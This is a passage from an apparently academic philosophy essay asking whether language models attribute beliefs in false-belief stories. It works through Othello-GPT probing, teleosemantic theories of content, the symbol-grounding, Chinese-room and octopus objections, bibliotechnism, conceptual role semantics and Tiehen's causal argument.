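They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time. They then edited the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black where it had been white. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared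 with 2.59.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network used a simpler code, recording each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Simple vector edits were enough to control its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

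Later researchers found that the network computes the board with many local rules. One neuron roughly follows the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are the opponent's. This rule is often right, but not always. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. For squares away from the centre, they switched off the neurons tied to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal. They concluded that the neurons do what the rules describe, but that other mechanisms also contribute.

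Millière and Buckner treat Othello-GPT as a paradigm case of exploited structure. They also note that its local rules sometimes conflict, and that nobody has found it playing out future moves, as the rat is supposed to do with routes. The local rules are not a decisive objection, since a cartographer can also use a mixture of methods to draw a usable map.

A more serious doubt is whether the edits tested that the network exploits relations between squares. Changing one square at a time shows that each square's state carries information and affects the moves, but vervet calls also carry information and affect behavior. Li and colleagues found that the geometry of their probes resembled the board's grid, but a jumbled version of the grid appeared even with an untrained network. The rules may be better evidence that the network exploits these relations, because they combine the states of squares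 that lie in a line, as the game does.

### Ruling out trivial models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 paper sets out when a network contains a "world model" that is not trivial. They set behaviour aside, since a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table. Their requirements carry over to false-belief stories:

- **Simple:** a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the model from the activations. A complicated probe might do the work itself.
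- **Learned:** no equally simple function can read it from the input. If Sally is mistaken in every story that contains the word "left", a probe could detect her mistake from the words alone.
- **Emergent:** no equally simple function can read it from the output. If the network is about to answer "basket", it is no surprise that its activations encode "basket".
- **Causal:** changing the model inside the network changes the output accordingly.

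They allow a model to be local, meaning that it works only in some situations, and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. A language model might use a local model to track beliefs about moved objects and something else for beliefs about people's motives.

### What would have to match in Sally's case

Shea's book sets beliefs and desires aside, although he has no argument that their content arises differently. Applying a structural theory to belief attribution therefore goes beyond the cases it was built for. The structure to be mirrored would include the agents, the events each of them has access to, the contents of their beliefs, and the way access changes those contents. For the marble, a simple version of the last part is:

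b(x, n) = the marble's place after event n, if x saw event n; otherwise b(x, n − 1)

Here b(x, n) is where agent x believes the marble is after event n. In the play, this gives:

| | After Sally puts the marble in the basket | After Anne moves it |
|---|---|---|
| The marble's place | basket | box |
| Sally's belief | basket | basket |
| Anne's belief | basket | box |

A network might have a state for every cell in this table and still not mirror the table's structure in the way this view requires. It would also need to use a common process to get from one column to the next, updating the state for each person who saw the event and leaving the others unchanged.

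The structure has to include access because a map of the room doesn't by itself determine whose beliefs it represents. A map with the marble in the basket fits both the room as Sally believes it to be and the room as it was five minutes ago equally well. It represents Sally's belief, and not just the past, only if it depends on what she saw and helps predict what she will do.

An experimenter could test for causal sensitivity by changing the state that represents whether Sally saw the move. Her belief state should then switch to the box, and so should the answers about her, while the answers about Anne stay the same. The experimenter could also extract the change that seeing the move makes to Anne's state and apply it to Sally's, much as Merullo and colleagues transferred their capital-city vector. But they found that the model used that vector only when it recalled facts from training, not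 when the answer was in the prompt. The vector also worked only for one-to-one relations, whereas Sally and Anne can believe the same thing. A network that handles a new false-belief story would therefore probably need a different mechanism.

Testing for success relevance requires stories in which a character's belief differs from what the usual pattern of words suggests. In most stories, a character who leaves the room will look for an object in its old place. But if Sally watches through a window, or Anne phones to tell her about the move, Sally should look in the new place. Following Williams's proposal, the experimenter would shift the activations to fit either what Sally could know or the usual pattern, and compare the effects on the answers. Such stories may be harder to find than cases where text is misleading about a capital city. A capital can change while people go on writing the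 old name, but people who write about beliefs use their own understanding of minds, so their words will usually follow what a character would believe.

A new character would provide another test. If the network treats the character's belief correctly based only on what the character has seen, the network's state for that belief gets its content from its place in the structure, like the unlabelled dot on the map.

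A system could also attribute beliefs without any structural representation. According to *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a comment on Shea's later work, Shea argues that language-like representations are not structural because the way they combine their parts puts few limits on which relations they can express. In Fodor's BELIEVES(Sally, IN(marble, basket)), no relation among the symbols has to mirror Sally's relation to the basket. A network that stored attributions in this form, as Camp's rat might store pairs of places, could still predict where Sally will look. A structural theorist would need some other explanation of what the network's entries mean.

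## The view that content comes from function

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function that selection or learning gave it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals have hearts. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. Teleosemantics uses the same idea to explain how a state in a brain or a machine can be wrong.

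### Why causes cannot explain mistakes

According to the simplest theory of content, a state means whatever reliably causes it. This theory has a problem with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. The state would mean "fly or bee", so it could never be wrong.

One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, with bright light and a close target. But conditions are good or bad only for some purpose. Calling bright light good for R assumes that R is for detecting flies, which the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor also argued that causes alone don't fix content, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes. His repair, in *Psychosemantics*, was that bees cause R only because flies do, whereas flies would cause R even if bees didn't. This could be true of a frog whatever its history. Still, something must make the bee link depend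 on the fly link, and the obvious explanation is that frogs have R for catching flies.

Function theorists start from that explanation. If R's function is to detect flies, it misrepresents when a bee sets it off. R doesn't have to be right very often to have that function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that prey animals may frequently misrepresent the presence of a predator, because a false alarm does far less harm than missing a real predator.

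An onlooker can be mistaken about Sally in the same way. Suppose Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble, and the onlooker doesn't notice Sally watching. The onlooker is in the same state as if Sally had seen nothing. On the simple theory, that state means "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, or she saw it moved and the onlooker missed this", and so it is true. If the state's function is to track what Sally believes, it is false.

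The idea also suggests how to investigate a wrong answer. Millière and Buckner describe a test for errors in grammar that carries over to beliefs. Suppose a language model answers that Sally will look in the box, and a probe reads the model's state for her belief as "box". The experimenter changes only that state, to "basket". If the model then answers correctly, the original error was probably a misrepresentation of her belief. If the probe had already read the state as "basket", the error arose later in the processing. The test assumes that "box" is the wrong value for this state, which only a theory of content can justify.

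### Where functions come from

Ruth Millikan calls the part of a system that uses a state the state's consumer. The consumer has a job, and in the past it managed that job because the state matched the world in a certain way. The state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) explains her view with the honeybee's dance. The dance prompts other bees to search for nectar, and it does this because its features correspond to where the nectar is. A dance that sends them to a field without nectar is false. In the frog, the consumers of R are the systems that catch and digest the prey. They have nourished frogs only when the target was food, so R means roughly "food here".

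Fred Dretske's account starts with what a state indicated before the system had a use for it. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly and is sick. From then on, the visual state that monarchs produce makes the jay leave them alone. Through learning, that state has come to control the jay's behaviour because it indicated monarchs, and so it has acquired the function of indicating them. When a harmless lookalike later triggers the state, the jay misrepresents the lookalike as a monarch.

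But if lookalikes were already around while the jay was learning, the state indicated "monarch or lookalike" from the start, so the original problem returns. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that theories that base content on past evolution or learning have persistent trouble giving states definite contents while also allowing them to be wrong. He proposes grounding content in the agent's ability to detect its own errors when its predictions fail. On this view, it would matter that an onlooker who expects Sally to go to the basket can notice the mistake when she walks to the box.

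Shea allows the widest range of histories. For him, a system's function is an outcome that it produces across varied circumstances and that was stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. Deliberate design can also give a system a function. In his theory of exploited correspondence, these functions determine what counts as success. His account suits neural networks, which have no evolutionary history but learn from feedback.

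The choice between these accounts can decide whether a system attributes a belief at all, although the accounts don't state this consequence. Suppose an onlooker has a state that tracks where Sally last saw the marble. If content depends on what the state indicated during learning, its content may be "Sally last saw the marble in the basket". On Millikan's theory, the content is what had to be true for predictions based on the state to succeed. If someone has told Sally that the marble was moved, the record of what she last saw is still correct, but the prediction that she will go to the basket fails. Predictions about where she will look, what she will say and what will surprise her all succeed when she believes that the marble is in the basket, so the content is "Sally believes the marble is in the basket". For Perner, a mere log of what people saw would not be an attribution of belief,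 but on Millikan's theory the same state could be one if the system uses it to make enough different predictions.

### Swampman

Historical theories of function have an odd consequence for anything without a history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman walks and talks like anyone else, and would say that Sally will look in the basket. But neither evolution nor learning has selected his brain states for anything, so on a strict historical theory he has no beliefs and attributes none to Sally.

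Millikan accepts this verdict. She holds that a lump of swamp matter that happens to be shaped like a heart has no function either, and that theorists shouldn't give much weight to intuitions about impossible coincidences. Shea's answer is milder. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, he accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled contents. But Swampman would soon begin to eat, learn and correct his mistakes, and these successes would give his states functions of their own. If content depends on the ability to detect errors, as Buckner proposes, Swampman would need that ability but no history.

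A trained network has a history, because its developers adjusted its weights over many rounds of feedback. If that history helps to determine what the network's states represent, an experimenter can't identify their content by examining the network alone. Two similar networks might have similar states when they process the same story, even though one learned to predict words and the other learned to satisfy users. An experimenter who used probing and patching would find that these states carry the same information and have the same effects, but their functions, and therefore their contents, could differ.

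### What next-token prediction selects for

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used a theory of function to argue that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could represent only language. His argument has these steps:

1. A descriptive representation has the function of carrying information about something, and it is correct when that thing is as the state indicates.
2. The parts of a system get such functions from what the whole system is for. A part has the function of tracking rashes only if tracking them helps the system do its job.
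3. The job comes from whatever shaped the system. A later use that did not shape it doesn't count, just as a chisel isn't for propping doors open even if someone uses it that way.
4. GPT-3's developers trained it only to continue text in likely ways.
5. Its states therefore have functions that concern words and their patterns, and none that concern the things the words describe.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without being given any helpful text. Butlin replied that likely sentences are often true. The model could name the king before John because sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, and a model that works this way would also repeat common misconceptions. He thought a medical chatbot, by contrast, could represent rashes even though it dealt only in text. Its job would be to diagnose, and it could do that reliably only if its record of the user's symptoms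 was accurate. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified his position.

By Butlin's 2021 argument, the state that led GPT-3 to answer "basket" would mean something like "a word for the first container is likely here". In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues, in Millikan's style, that the vectors one algorithm produces for words describe facts about the contexts in which those words appear. This supports Butlin's conclusion for simple word vectors, but it doesn't settle what a transformer's later layers represent when it reads a story.

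Butlin's argument is weakest in the move from step 4 to step 5. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Natural selection favours only traits that help an animal leave descendants, yet frogs have states whose function is to detect flies. Butlin's second step allows for such functions, since a state gets a function if it helps the system do its job. The question is whether representing what a text describes helps a network predict the text.

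Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively than in the rest of their paper, that training a network only to predict text sometimes favours internal states that track the situations the text describes. If each of a hundred situations can be described in a thousand ways, a network that memorises has to store 100,000 descriptions, while a network that identifies the situation can also handle new descriptions. Tracking the situation therefore makes prediction more efficient. They also draw on the mathematics of compression. The lowest prediction error corresponds to the shortest encoding of the text, and the shortest encoding of complex data reflects how the data came about. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves and came to represent the board. They expect the same of language models only in limited domains, because ordinary text doesn't follow strict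 rules as a board game does.

Grindrod objects that a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably also learn to predict it well, so successful prediction does not by itself require states about the world. This shows that the training objective isn't enough, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also relies on the text. Text written by people describes situations that help to explain which words come next, whereas the artificial language describes no situations.

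### What human ratings select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about training that comes after prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, sets two conditions for a state to be about the world. It must stand in the right causal and informational relation to what it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that a chatbot can meet both:

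1. People write text partly in response to the world, so a model trained on the text has indirect causal links to what the text is about. Most people's links to enriched uranium are just as indirect.
2. Developers then give the model prompts, some of them factual questions, and have it write several replies to each.
3. People rank the replies by standards that usually include truthfulness, and the developers train a second model to predict the rankings.
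4. The developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly.
5. Whether a reply is true depends on how the world is. States that carry information about the world therefore survive the training because they help to produce true replies.
6. Those states now have the function of carrying that information. When the chatbot gets a fact wrong because of them, it misrepresents the world.

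Even a chatbot that often invents facts can have such states, because the argument requires only a standard of success that depends on the world, and training provides one. Standards other than truth also meet this requirement to some extent, since whether a reply helps someone depends on what happens outside the conversation.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Anyone who used GPT-3 as a chatbot before such training could see how capable it was, and it beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks. He concludes that the inner states of these models don't satisfy theories of mental content, and instead looks for the meaning of their words in the language they share with people.

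But the size of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect on function. A few small cuts in a blank key determine which lock it is for. On Dretske's theory, learning can recruit a state that already exists. Training on prediction might produce a state that carries information about cities, and a short period of training on ratings might then give that state the function of carrying it.

A more troubling objection concerns step 5. Raters reward answers they take to be true, so if they share a misconception, training favours the false answer that matches it. A critic could say that the states that survive training have the function of tracking what raters think. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that developers ask for true answers, and that raters usually recognise such answers because they are true. This reply is weaker for facts that raters seldom check.

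### What newer training changes

Both Butlin's argument and Grindrod's main evidence concern GPT-3. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 have had much more training after the prediction stage. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding. The model attempts each task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers or passing tests. Millière and Buckner note that models taught to write out their reasoning consistently outperform ordinary ones on reasoning tasks. In a blog post on their published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. Grindrod's premise that training after the prediction stage is marginal now looks doubtful. Butlin's fourth step is false of these models, although his argument still applies to a network trained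 only to predict.

Automatic checks also answer part of the objection about raters, because code passes or fails its tests whatever a rater thinks of it. Many models also use tools to search files and run programs, then act on the results, so their success can depend on the state of a computer as well as on the wording of a reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models trained on images, the robot's bodily states and its actions. Some internal states in these models persist because they help to choose actions that have the intended effect on the world.

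These functions are specific to the training, however. A reward for working code gives a state the function of tracking what the code does, not what Sally believes. A model can acquire a function about beliefs this way only if some of its training tasks depend on what somebody believes. For example, an agent sharing a folder with a colleague might fail unless it accounts for the colleague not having seen the latest version of a file. If the training task is only a false-belief story with an answer key, the checker compares the reply with what a person decided the story implied.

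Tool use also makes it harder to say what has the function. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to a planning module or to the temporary state of the whole system. If an agent notes that the colleague hasn't seen the file, and the model later reads the note and acts on it, the belief attribution may belong to the model and the notes together.

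### What a state for Sally's belief could be for

Sally does not exist, so she has no beliefs, and no training process can have selected a state because it tracked them. Williams raises the more general difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so words often occur without what they refer to. Human children face a version of this puzzle, because in the original experiment Sally is a doll. They learn to track beliefs by dealing with parents and playmates, who really have them, and then apply the ability to the doll. A language model needs something in its history that plays the same role as the parents and playmates. There are at least three candidates, and the arguments for them here extend the theories above to a case they were not designed for.

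On one answer, the function of the network's state is to track what the story implies about Sally. Stories and their readers are real, so there is a fact about what the story implies, and the state can get it wrong, for example by treating Sally as having seen the move when the story says she had left. The state can also carry information about the writer's own attribution, because the writer understood Sally to be mistaken and chose the words accordingly. Prediction training alone might give the state this function.

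Butlin's argument suggests a thinner version of the content, on which the state tracks only which word is likely. The two versions differ when a story takes an unlikely turn. Suppose Sally, who had seen nothing, walked straight to the box, and Anne asked, "How did you know?" The word "box" was unlikely, so a state that tracked only the next word was wrong. A state that tracked what the story implies about Sally's belief was right, and it still helps the network predict Anne's question. If a network uses a state in this way, the richer content explains more of its success. Readers who say what a novel implies about its heroine's beliefs use the concept of belief even though they know she doesn't exist, and the network's state could likewise be about belief without being about a real believer.

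The model's user is a better candidate for a real believer. Suppose a user asks for help with a website and says the server is running, but the log they pasted shows that it crashed. A useful reply has to take account of both the crash and the user's mistake. Here the belief exists, and it caused the user's words, which caused the model's state. If raters prefer replies that clear up such mistakes, training can select the state because it tracks what users believe. Even raters' tendency to reward agreement would help, since a model can reliably agree with people only by tracking their opinions.

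This would account for a function that concerns users, but not yet one that concerns Sally. A model might use separate processes to handle a user's mistake and a character's mistake. To find out, experimenters could locate a component that the model uses to track what users believe, change it and then ask about Sally. If the answers about her also changed, the model would be applying to her an ability that training had selected for its use with people who have real beliefs, as a child does with the doll.

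The most general answer is that the function concerns agents of every kind. Training text includes letters, news reports and court records as well as stories, and much of it describes real people who missed something or were misinformed. Writers also use their understanding of real people when they invent characters. A single process for working out what someone in a given position would believe would therefore help a network predict all these texts, and preference training could strengthen that process. Sally would then be a special case, and the state about her could have a function in the same way that a state about a newly met person does. Shea's requirement that a function produce its outcome across varied circumstances fits this answer particularly well. The requirement also makes the answer easy to refute, since a network that uses one method for moved objects, another for mislabelled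 boxes and none for misinformed people has no such general function.

Even a general process might track something other than belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may divide the world differently from people because their training and standards of success differ so much from ours. A network could have a state for "what this character will act on", which would cover both false beliefs and habits, such as always looking in the same drawer. In most stories, this state would work as well as one for belief. It would fail for a character who walks to the basket out of habit but knows that the marble has moved, and so should not be surprised to find the basket empty.

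## The objection that text-trained systems only borrow their meaning

Many philosophers doubt that a machine trained on text has any meanings of its own. On their view, a language model's words mean something only to the people who wrote its training text and the people who read its replies.

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which a belief about an iceberg has and the iceberg itself lacks. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe the common view that sentences and pictures have only derived intentionality. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use it to communicate. Their beliefs have original intentionality, meaning they are about him without anyone having to interpret them.

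Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia on a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might take it for a person, but it is still a tool. If its astronomy entry says that Ptolemy believed the Sun goes round the Earth, the computer can print that sentence, but the writer of the entry attributed the belief to Ptolemy. The objection is that a chatbot is a very elaborate version of this encyclopedia. When it prints "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", only the reader attributes a belief to Sally.

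### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call some of the sheets "a story," others "questions," and the shapes he hands out "answers." His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

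Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about things a story left unsaid, such as whether a customer who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. His argument applies equally to Sally's story. Searle would hand out the characters for "the basket" without knowing that the story concerned a girl, a marble or a mistake. He would do everything the computer does and understand nothing, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his view, computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", and their apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of their programmers and users.

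Some of Searle's critics said that the man in the Chinese room is just one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and would still understand no Chinese. This reply is weaker than Searle thought, because it shows only that the man can't tell what the Chinese story is about. The critics' claim was about the system he runs, and he need not have access to whatever that system understands. Searle allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would understand, but he didn't say which powers matter or how anyone could detect them.

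Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the search only leads to more words. A person who already has a language might manage it, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages using their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way. Unlike Searle, he proposes a solution: connect the basic words to the ability to recognise things by sight, for example to tell horses from mules and donkeys. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that if enough of the defining words get their meaning from a source like this, definitions can supply the rest.

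Harnad criticized programs that manipulate arbitrary symbols, and he hoped that neural networks would help connect the symbols to the world. But a network that receives only text also seems able to relate words only to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Searle meant his criticism to cover neural networks too.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the case against language models directly. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

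M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression e to an intent i that a speaker can use e to convey, and understanding e means recovering i from it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system that sees only expressions cannot learn M, because it never sees the intents.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase B often used.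 When an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, O has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer predicts what a language model will fail at. O learned from the messages of two people, while a modern model learns from trillions of words, many of them about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could still say that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however fluent it became. Their argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict strings, and the leading models now have other training as well.

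### What this implies for "believes"

Applied to belief attribution, the objection runs as follows:

1. To attribute a belief to Sally, a system needs a state that means that she believes something.
2. A system trained only on text has no states with meanings of their own. Its symbols mean something only to its users.
3. It therefore attributes no beliefs, however good its answers are.

Step 2 is weaker for "believes" than for "coconut". O has trouble with coconuts because it has never seen one, but nobody has seen a belief. Leslie made the same point about children, who cannot learn what "pretend" refers to by looking. If text-trained systems lack sight, that is a smaller obstacle to understanding "believes" than to understanding "coconut".

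The octopus story also assumes the ability that is in dispute. O pretends to be B, and A believes it. An animal that did this deliberately would have to expect A to mistake it for someone else, and so would be attributing a false belief to A. It could do so without knowing the English word "believes", so having the ability is different from knowing the word. The example doesn't show that training on text produces this ability, because a language model doesn't start with an octopus's mind.

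### If human meaning is borrowed too

Dennett rejects the contrast between original and borrowed meaning on which the objection rests. He describes a drinks machine built in the United States that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Its makers wanted it to detect quarters, so Q "means" that a quarter is present, and the machine makes an error when a metal slug triggers Q. If a company in Panama then chooses the machine because it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin that the machine can't tell from a quarter, Q means that a quarter-balboa is present. The machine now makes an error when an American quarter triggers Q, although nothing inside it has changed. Nearly everyone agrees that there is no deeper fact about what Q really means.

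Fodor, Searle and Dretske think people are different. Suppose someone secretly takes Jones to a planet where "schmorses" live, animals that only trained biologists can distinguish from horses. Jones looks at one. Those who believe in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about whether he wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse, even if nobody could find out which. Dennett denies this. He holds that a shopping list stored in a shopper's brain has only derived intentionality, just as a list on paper does. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argues that natural selection plays the part for people that the designers play for the drinks machine.

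It is odd to say that we borrow meaning from natural selection. A shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper who means something by it, but natural selection doesn't mean anything. Someone who believes in original intentionality could say that Dennett has explained where it comes from and wrongly called it borrowed. But this doesn't help the objection to language models. If a process without thoughts can produce meaning, then training might too, depending on what it selected for. So Dennett's reply removes a reason to think that machines can't attribute beliefs, but doesn't show that any of them do.

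Dennett's view also applies to the question of whether a network's state tracks what Sally believes or only what she will act on. If the two descriptions predict the network's behaviour equally well, he would say that there is no further fact about which is right, and that the same is true of a person's brain.

### Words that refer because a community uses them

Another group of replies starts from theories of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On these theories, a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to when someone first gave it to its bearer. A schoolchild who knows only that Ptolemy was "some Greek", or has him confused with someone else, can still refer to Ptolemy. According to Millière and Buckner, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to language models in 2024, arguing that if ignorant and mistaken speakers can refer, then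 a model's words can too, provided the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right historical links.

But Kripke also required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Otherwise, someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" would be referring to the emperor. It is unclear whether language models can have such an intention. In 2025, Koch argued that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to reproduce the patterns of existing text, which keeps new uses consistent with old ones. Pepp, also in 2025, dropped the requirement. She pointed to children and to people who repeat a word involuntarily, and argued that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference.

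Koch's argument concerns proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It isn't clear that "believes" belongs with either. If belief is a natural kind that people first picked out by its typical cases, the historical chain could work for "believes" as it does for "water". If belief is instead whatever plays a certain role in a person's mind, that role matters rather than the history of the word.

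Even if the chain gives the word a reference, using the word doesn't amount to attributing a belief. A two-year-old might learn to repeat "Daddy thinks it's raining". On Pepp's view, her word "thinks" could refer to thinking, but on Perner's view, she attributes no belief to Daddy unless she understands that he could be wrong. Inherited reference therefore answers the objection that a model's words are meaningless marks, but it is too weak a condition to settle whether the model attributes beliefs.

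### Language models as libraries

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept that a model's words have only derived meaning and argue that this is no defect. Their view, bibliotechnism, is that language models are cultural technologies like libraries. The models' outputs are meaningful because they causally inherit meaning from text that people wrote. Emma Borg took a similar position in 2025, holding that a model's sentences have their ordinary meaning through deference to the linguistic community, but that models lack the original intentionality needed for agency or conscious understanding.

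As Millière and Buckner explain, Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a problem for this view. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and give a new name to one of its parts. No earlier text used that name for that part, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond by adding an interpretationist account of attitudes, close to Dennett's. On this account, if crediting the model with beliefs and intentions gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour, it has them, including the intention to introduce a name. Pepp suggests that a more basic ability might be enough, namely having a particular object in mind, which a model might acquire by processing its inputs and its own text.

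Belief attribution raises a parallel problem that these authors don't discuss. A library contains only attributions that some writer made. Suppose again that a user thinks a crashed server is running, and that the chatbot replies, "You seem to think the server is still up." The sentence is meaningful even if it is entirely new, because its words have their usual meanings and the rules of English combine them. But the writers of the training text never heard of this user, and the user wasn't thinking about their own mistake. If anyone or anything attributed the belief before the user read the reply, it was the chatbot. A defender of the library view must either say that there was no attribution until the user read the sentence, or add something like Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationism. A representationalist who rejects interpretationism would instead look for a state that represented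 the user's belief while the model produced the reply.

### Meaning from a word's place among other words

According to conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block defended in 1986, a concept gets its meaning from its role in a wider system of thought, above all from the inferences to and from it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn such roles. They noted that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to what they refer to. People use concepts when they write, so text is good evidence of how those concepts are related.

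"Believes" suits this view well. Much of what a person knows in grasping the word consists of connections: people usually believe what they see, they act on their beliefs to get what they want, they are surprised when a belief turns out false, and a person can believe what isn't so but cannot know it. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, uses a method from the philosopher David Lewis to show how connections can define mental words. His toy theory says that bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Replacing the mental words with variables gives:

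∃x∃y (bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting)

"Pain" then refers to whatever fills the place of x, and "anxiety" to whatever fills the place of y. Someone who had never seen either word could learn both from this sentence if they understood "causes" and the words for damage and nail-biting.

Text contains a great deal about how red relates to other colours, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) cites studies of models' colour concepts as evidence that internal representations can mirror that structure. But a reader who knew all these relations might still not know what red looks like. A belief doesn't look like anything, so an account of its connections seems to leave out less. If this argument about what the two words require is right, a text-trained model's concept of belief should be closer to the human one than its concept of red. An opponent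 could answer that people also know beliefs from having them, and that this may matter as much for understanding "believes" as colour vision does for understanding "red".

Millière and Buckner list several problems for the approach:

- If every connection contributes to the meaning, then changing one changes them all, and no two speakers mean quite the same thing by "believes".
- Block himself doubted whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to fix it, and it is hard to get from a pattern of inferences to conditions under which a thought is true.
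- A model that has learned which words go together may not be making the inferences that give a concept its role.
- In Block's version, concepts connect to perception at one end and to action at the other. Language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

The lack of perception and action matters most for belief, because belief connects to seeing and doing. A child can watch Sally's eyes and hands, but a text-only model has only phrases such as "Sally saw" and "Sally looked". Harnad's problem then applies to the words around "believes" as well. If "see", "look" and "basket" have meaning for the model by some other route, "believes" could get its meaning from them, as a dictionary definition works for a reader who knows enough of its words. If they don't, connecting "believes" to them doesn't define it. On this account, "believes" is no harder to ground than the rest of the vocabulary,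 and may need little further grounding once a model has grounded words for perception and action.

### Tiehen's causal argument

Tiehen grants that a model's words have their conventional meaning. He argues on other grounds that no state of the model could be about a belief:

1. Theory of mind is a causal theory. It consists of claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action", and nobody can have the concept of belief without it.
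2. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
3. Language models therefore have no theory of mind and no concept of belief.

He adds that to assert something is to intend to cause a belief in someone, so language models can't make assertions either.

The second premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might bring rain, or a long drought might both make people pray and tend to end in rain. The economists who studied the records favour the drought explanation. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is the probability of rain when the church is seen to pray, and P(rain | do(prayer)) is its probability when someone intervenes to make the church pray. The first can be higher than the overall probability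 of rain even when the second is not. Observed correlations alone never determine which causal explanation is true, so Pearl concludes that a learner must start with some causal assumptions, and ordinary neural networks start with none.

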